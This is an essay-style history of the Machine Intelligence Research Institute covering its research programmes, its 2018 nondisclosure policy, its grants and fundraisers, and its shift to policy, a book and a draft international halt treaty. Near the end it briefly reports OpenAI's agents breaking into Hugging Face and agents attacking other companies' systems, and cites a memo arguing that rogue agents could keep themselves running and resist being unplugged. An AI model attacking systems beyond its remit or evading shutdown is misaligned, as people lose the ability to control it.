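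The best argument for the research was that it was basic science. Dewey compared it to Faraday and Maxwell's work on electromagnetism, which began in confusion and led to engineering that nobody could have planned. Another argument was diversification. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his post, a commenter quoted the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who valued MIRI's work because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. A funder can accept this argument along with Dewey's 10% figure, and Open Philanthropy seems to have done so, since three months later it gave MIRI a much larger grant than before.

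Dewey's doubts are a stronger objection to the hope that a finished theory would describe real AI systems than to the more modest hope that such work would help researchers think clearly. MIRI came to emphasise the more modest hope.

### The research that began in 2017

By then MIRI had begun another programme, much of it software work. It told donors in the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* that it was exploring new directions while continuing with agent foundations. MIRI later called 2017 a "big transitional year" because the new projects relied much more on programming.

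*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gave the fullest public account of this research. Most machine learning relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. Soares expected AI built this way to remain too opaque to align. MIRI was therefore looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, and writing software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

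The aim was still what Soares called "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, he said that at ten he could make no sense of adding eight to infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700, but at 20 he could, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts. He thought software would speed up this kind of progress because good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual type of mathematician. In 2018 he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years and had added eight by December 2019.

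### Nondisclosed by default

In the same post, dated 22 November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, which it would usually do because it expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason for not publishing was that a good theory of alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to tell in advance whether it would. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in a calculation, and discovering it does nothing to make computers faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a picture, but machine learning grew out of it. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them could do harm.

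He also reported that researchers had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is plausible, but the evidence came from the researchers' own impressions, including his. MIRI also kept its research private because it was in a hurry. Explaining half-formed ideas took effort, and Soares thought outsiders would benefit little. Few outsiders used even the finished results, such as logical induction.

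The policy had exceptions from the start. MIRI had just published *Embedded Agency*, a long introduction to the problem of agents that are part of their world. In a fundraising post late that year, it listed other recent public results in agent foundations, which it described as relatively small. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined in 2018, continued to work publicly. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of all its work.

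Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce feedback from outside scientists and give donors less evidence by which to judge its work. He expected MIRI to feel most of these effects "in full". The policy also removed the main check on the 2017 programme. Reviewers had been able to read and criticise the agent foundations papers, but outsiders had to judge the new work mostly from MIRI's own accounts of its progress.

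### Grants and fundraisers

The timeline's Financial rows show MIRI relying more and more on one funder as its public fundraisers shrank.

| Year | Open Philanthropy grant | Year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | no row |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | about $2.5 million from over 300 donors |
| 2018 | no row | $951,817 from 348 donors |
| 2019 | $2,112,500 over two years | $601,120 from over 259 donors |
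| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | none held |

The growth of Open Philanthropy's grants is limited evidence that it approved of MIRI's work, because other factors also affected their size. It made the first grant despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. For the second, it cited a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by one machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding. It also said that it now funded more groups in the field, so a large grant would look less like an endorsement of MIRI. A separate committee set the amounts in 2019 and 2020, and $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it through Open Philanthropy.

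The fundraisers fell by about three-quarters in two years. In February 2020 MIRI listed possible reasons why the 2019 one had brought in less than earlier ones, particularly that of 2017:

- Cryptocurrency prices had fallen.
- The nondisclosure policy made the research harder to evaluate.
- A change in US tax law encouraged people to combine several years' gifts into one.
- There were fewer chances to have donations matched.
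- Donors thought MIRI needed extra money less than before.
- A few large gifts had distorted the totals.
- Some donors had given up well-paid jobs to work on such problems directly.
- Others had already given what they could when MIRI's need seemed urgent.

Secrecy probably explains little of the first fall. Soares announced the policy four days before the 2018 fundraiser opened, so donors could have reacted to it, but there is no sign that many of them left. Instead, the average gift fell from about $8,000 to about $2,700. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given $763,970 in 2017, equal to about half of the drop in the total. The policy more plausibly explains part of the fall in 2019, when the number of donors also fell, but the totals are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other reasons on the list.

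Starting from 2017 also makes the decline look worse. In summer 2015 MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, close to the result for 2019. The stored copy of the timeline has no row for that fundraiser and still has "maybe fundraisers" on its to-do list. Summer and year-end fundraisers are not exactly comparable, but the 2015 result suggests that 2017, with its cryptocurrency boom, was the unusual year.

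### The end of the 2017 programme

In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making "steady progress" on the new research, though the concrete results had disappointed it. But in *2020 updates and strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The research was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before general AI arrived.

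Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Because MIRI had never published the technical details, outsiders could not help him decide, and other researchers could learn very little from the failure. The verdict did not apply to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support until the team working on it left in 2024.

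Some of the staff on the programme left, some tried to rescue parts of it, and others moved on to new experiments. The leadership was no more hopeful about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from other groups. MIRI had no new plan yet, so it held no fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case once it had a plan.

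## 2021 to 2026: from alignment research to policy and public communication

### Looking for a new plan

MIRI began 2021 without a main research programme, but it soon had enough money to look for a new one without rushing. According to Timelines Wiki, it announced two cryptocurrency gifts on 13 May: $15,592,829 in MakerDAO tokens from an anonymous donor and $4,378,159 in ether from Vitalik Buterin. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the rest from 2025. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so the two gifts equalled about three years' spending. With the grants of 2020, they let MIRI go without a fundraiser until December 2025.

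Since 2020, MIRI had been considering leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. In July 2021 it decided to stay for the time being, partly because it was unsure of its long-term strategy.

Much of MIRI's public work in these two years was arguing with other researchers and writing up its views. In November 2021 it began publishing private conversations that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had held with people such as Karnofsky, Tallinn and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky wrote around then that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives many reasons to expect general AI to end in catastrophe.

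Christiano replied in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that the risks were severe, but he thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about alignment research and expected more from experiments. The timeline lists this reply under 19 June 2023, but it almost certainly appeared a year earlier, two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay. The later date makes a dispute among researchers look like a response to the publicity Yudkowsky received in 2023.

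MIRI also tried one new project, the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI wanted people to write stories in the style of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and annotate them with the thoughts behind each step. A language model trained on such stories might learn to produce its own visible thoughts, which would make it easier to understand. In late 2021 MIRI offered $200,000 for a first dataset and another $1 million for expanding it tenfold. It closed the project on 14 May 2024 because few people had taken up the offer and the data had arrived so slowly that machine learning had changed in the meantime.

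In July 2022 MIRI paused its newsletter and public communications while it worked on its strategy. Yudkowsky reached his largest audience during the pause. In February 2023 he gave a pessimistic interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in a *TIME* article on 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. When the newsletter returned, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the article had been the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and had led to a question at a White House press briefing.

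### The case for putting policy first

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained its new direction in a strategy update on 4 January 2024. MIRI had thought an enforceable international halt so difficult that solving alignment seemed more likely, despite little progress in alignment research. By the end of 2023 it thought the opposite, because it had become less hopeful about alignment research and more hopeful about governments.

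The loss of hope came partly from MIRI's own failed research and partly from the systems behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which suggested that developers might need few or no new ideas to build AI capable of destroying the world. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that general AI would arrive in nine years.

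The new hope came from the public response. Many people without technical training had reacted sensibly to Yudkowsky's interview and article. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had warned publicly about AI, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a Senate forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. Naik was therefore right to suspect that ChatGPT had much to do with the change of course, although MIRI had already been looking for a new plan for two years.

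Bourgon set out three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep careless or malicious people from controlling it. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. The second objective, public communication, was mainly a way to achieve the first. The third was research, some of which would support the other two.

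MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary. Bourgon wrote that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

There was little evidence that governments might act. A popular article and a well-attended forum showed that people would listen, but not that governments would agree to a treaty. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate such risks, offered a little outside support, saying its own measurements of the *TIME* article's effect were "pretty good". Bourgon's case for policy work was that, although it was "very unlikely to save us", every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

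Five weeks earlier, Bourgon (2023) had still described MIRI, in his written statement to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

### Objections and replies

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the overall choice in a footnote to the update itself. She accepted that MIRI could help with publicity and policy in the short term, but thought that over a longer period it had more to offer than other groups in research. She wanted it to hire more people for empirical research and to do technical work that regulators could use, such as designing safety standards and the measurements behind them. In her view, technical arguments aimed at government science advisers and decision makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from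 influencing the companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

In the discussion on LessWrong, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in the forum's debates on AI, worried that MIRI could lose credibility if it told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and researchers then seemed to make progress. Most people could not tell if the progress was illusory, and they might stop listening to MIRI about any other danger. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI should say what it believed and accept the loss of trust if it was wrong. The employee added that MIRI did not rely on this point alone. Policymakers could fairly easily confirm that alignment was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it, but would struggle to confirm that a solution was generations away.

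The same employee admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not assume that alignment would not be solved in time. Wei Dai's case for a pause did not depend on that assumption. He thought there was about a 50% chance that failed alignment would lose most of the future's value, and about the same chance of losing it if alignment succeeded, because people might misuse the power it gave them. He considered either risk more than enough to justify a pause. His argument seems to us a safer basis for MIRI's policy, because apparent progress on alignment would weaken it less. MIRI objected that talking about people misusing AI would encourage governments to race for it.

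Another commenter thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. Perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 19th century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light, until Einstein showed it was unnecessary. A field with the wrong concepts can look hopeless just before someone finds the right ones. That is a good reason to fund people with unusual ideas, but relying on such a discovery was a less reassuring plan for MIRI because its researchers expected general AI in about nine years.

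On the EA Forum copy of the update, a commenter who supported MIRI's change of direction asked whether staff recruited for technical research could do policy and outreach well.

### The timeline's account of the change

The timeline's row for the strategy update has the wrong date and misdescribes the content. It gives 14 January 2024, but a blog post dated 13 January already linked to the update. It also describes a shift towards "more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation", which Bourgon did not announce, and leaves out the shift to policy. The part of the update closest to that description is Thiergart's dissent from the decision.

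In the leadership change, Bourgon became chief executive, Soares moved from executive director to president, Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. The timeline dates all of this to April 2023, but Bourgon wrote that MIRI had announced his new role in October. Both dates could be right if the change took effect months before the announcement. The timeline handles a similar case better, giving separate 2018 dates for when Edward Kmett joined MIRI and when MIRI announced it.

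### Governance work and the end of agent foundations

Some readers wanted MIRI to work on policy before it did. One commenter on the leadership announcement, in the thread *I'm excited to see MIRI focus more on public communications*, suggested a policy division, saying that Congress was unusually eager to learn about AI and almost nobody was presenting MIRI's case there.

In April 2024 MIRI launched a team for technical governance, which is research on how governments could design and verify rules for AI. Its first members were Thiergart and Peter Barnett. The team's plans included work on safety standards, which was part of what Thiergart had asked for in her dissent. In May it answered requests for comment from a US agency on AI models whose weights anyone can download, from the United Nations on global governance, and from the White House budget office on government purchases of AI.

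Later that month MIRI published its communications strategy for bringing about a worldwide halt. MIRI planned a website, a book for general readers and a detailed online reference. According to the timeline, it ruled out grassroots campaigning and demonstrating what AI could do.

The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left in June to work independently. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not fund the research the pause was meant to allow time for. Another replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, and it was still sponsoring a small amount at the end of 2025. The first commenter also wondered whether an institute seeking a ban on research into machine intelligence needed a new name. MIRI had chosen its name in 2013 to remain suitable if its direction changed, but the name did not suit this change.

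### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. One of the book's main ideas is that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Developers train an AI without fully understanding the result, instead of writing its behaviour line by line as they would for ordinary software.

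The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) told donors that reviewers were often polarised, with some calling it essential and others dismissing it. An unusual mix of people endorsed the book, including Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

MIRI released a draft treaty with the book, and its governance team developed the draft into a longer proposal that November. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed stopping dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. The agreement would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

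Verification is the difficult part, since a country that stopped would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. In another report, the governance team looked at how governments could locate AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and test what existing models can do.

In the published version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that with delay, better AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective. For example, if developers learn to build powerful systems with fewer chips, monitoring chips will reveal less.

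Critics also objected that the proposal had no plan for ending the halt. In *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one participant replied that it would create an international body with the power to change the rules, and that a rival proposal did not clearly have a better exit plan. The international body would still need a way to recognise when lifting the ban would be safe. Bourgon had acknowledged in the 2024 update that regulators might find this hard.

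### Evidence of influence

There is good evidence that politicians have paid attention to MIRI, but only weak evidence that it has changed policy. In December 2025 MIRI told donors that its conversations with policymakers felt much more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI did not name the members, and it had a reason to report such remarks because it was raising money. It also said it was too early to assess the book's effect or to know whether the conversations would lead to action.

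Some of the attention is on public record. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in November 2025. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and announced in February that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI (2026) noted in its March newsletter that his full announcement referred to the book. This reference is the most direct connection between the book and a proposed law, but it does not show that Sherman would have acted differently without the book. MIRI also pointed out that a domestic bill was not the international agreement it wanted.

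Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. At a forum on 30 April, Sanders called for international cooperation but said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Scher and colleagues likewise wrote in 2026 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

Any change in opinion since then is hard to credit to MIRI, because other events also alarmed people. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread so widely when many similar ones had not.

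### Money since 2025

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. It wanted reserves of $16 million, enough for two years, so it set out to raise $6 million in December. The budget was divided fairly evenly between operations, outreach and research, though the research was now largely governance work.

| Source | Amount |
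|---|---|
| Individual donors, December 2025 | $1,802,437 |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 |
| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |

The 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, or 57% of its target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls it MIRI's largest fundraiser ever. This is true only if the matching grant is counted, since individuals gave less than the $2.5 million raised in 2017. About 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI had not known whether its existing supporters would fund policy and publicity work, and many did.

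The two later gifts mattered much more. MIRI said that they and the fundraiser had roughly tripled its reserves. By the figures above, reserves would have risen from $10 million to about $26 million before any spending in 2026, which is closer to two and a half times as much. That would cover about three years at the median budget. The largest gift came from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had funded most of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI through their foundation, Good Ventures.

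Donors still had few ways to judge what they were paying for. When a reader of MIRI's fundraising post on the EA Forum asked for a list of outputs and budgets, an employee answered that past work was a poor guide because MIRI intended to try things it had never done. The employee offered the book as some evidence that MIRI could succeed at something unfamiliar. MIRI's policy work is much more public than its secret research was, but its effects may be just as hard for donors to measure.

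### Publicity and policy in 2026

MIRI spent part of the money on staff, and by March 2026 its communications team had grown from 5 to 13. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It also covers jobs, privacy and other subjects, and MIRI hopes that people who come for those will become more interested in the risk of extinction. In 2024 Yudkowsky had complained that grouping such different problems under the name "AI safety" distracted from that risk. StopWatch covers them alongside extinction risk without treating them as the same problem.

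MIRI had also moved closer to the grassroots campaigning it had ruled out in 2024. It advertised marches in San Francisco, and Soares planned to speak at one in March. In June it asked supporters to contact their political representatives about an international halt, after Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. It also published a summary of its earlier work on four ways governments might respond to AI that was about to surpass people. The team concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In a memo last updated on 13 October, Joe Rogero collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to argue that China was willing to cooperate on governing AI. The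 memo responds to the common objection that China would never agree to a halt, though public statements are limited evidence of what a government would accept in a treaty.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed a year in which AI agents had gone from automating hours of programming to attacking other companies' systems. MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. Later that autumn, MIRI published a policy statement by Aaron Scher, a governance researcher who had joined in 2024. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on MIRI's behalf, making it an institutional position. Another memo disputed that a company or government could simply unplug a rogue AI agent, on the grounds that agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running without people.

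In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. The terms include the loss of control over AI agents, with the attack on Hugging Face as an example, and AI companies' broken safety promises.

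In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it did not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill people. In rcc's view, the film's emotional appeal therefore established only that extinction would be bad. Another user thought these omissions mattered less because many people already distrusted AI companies.
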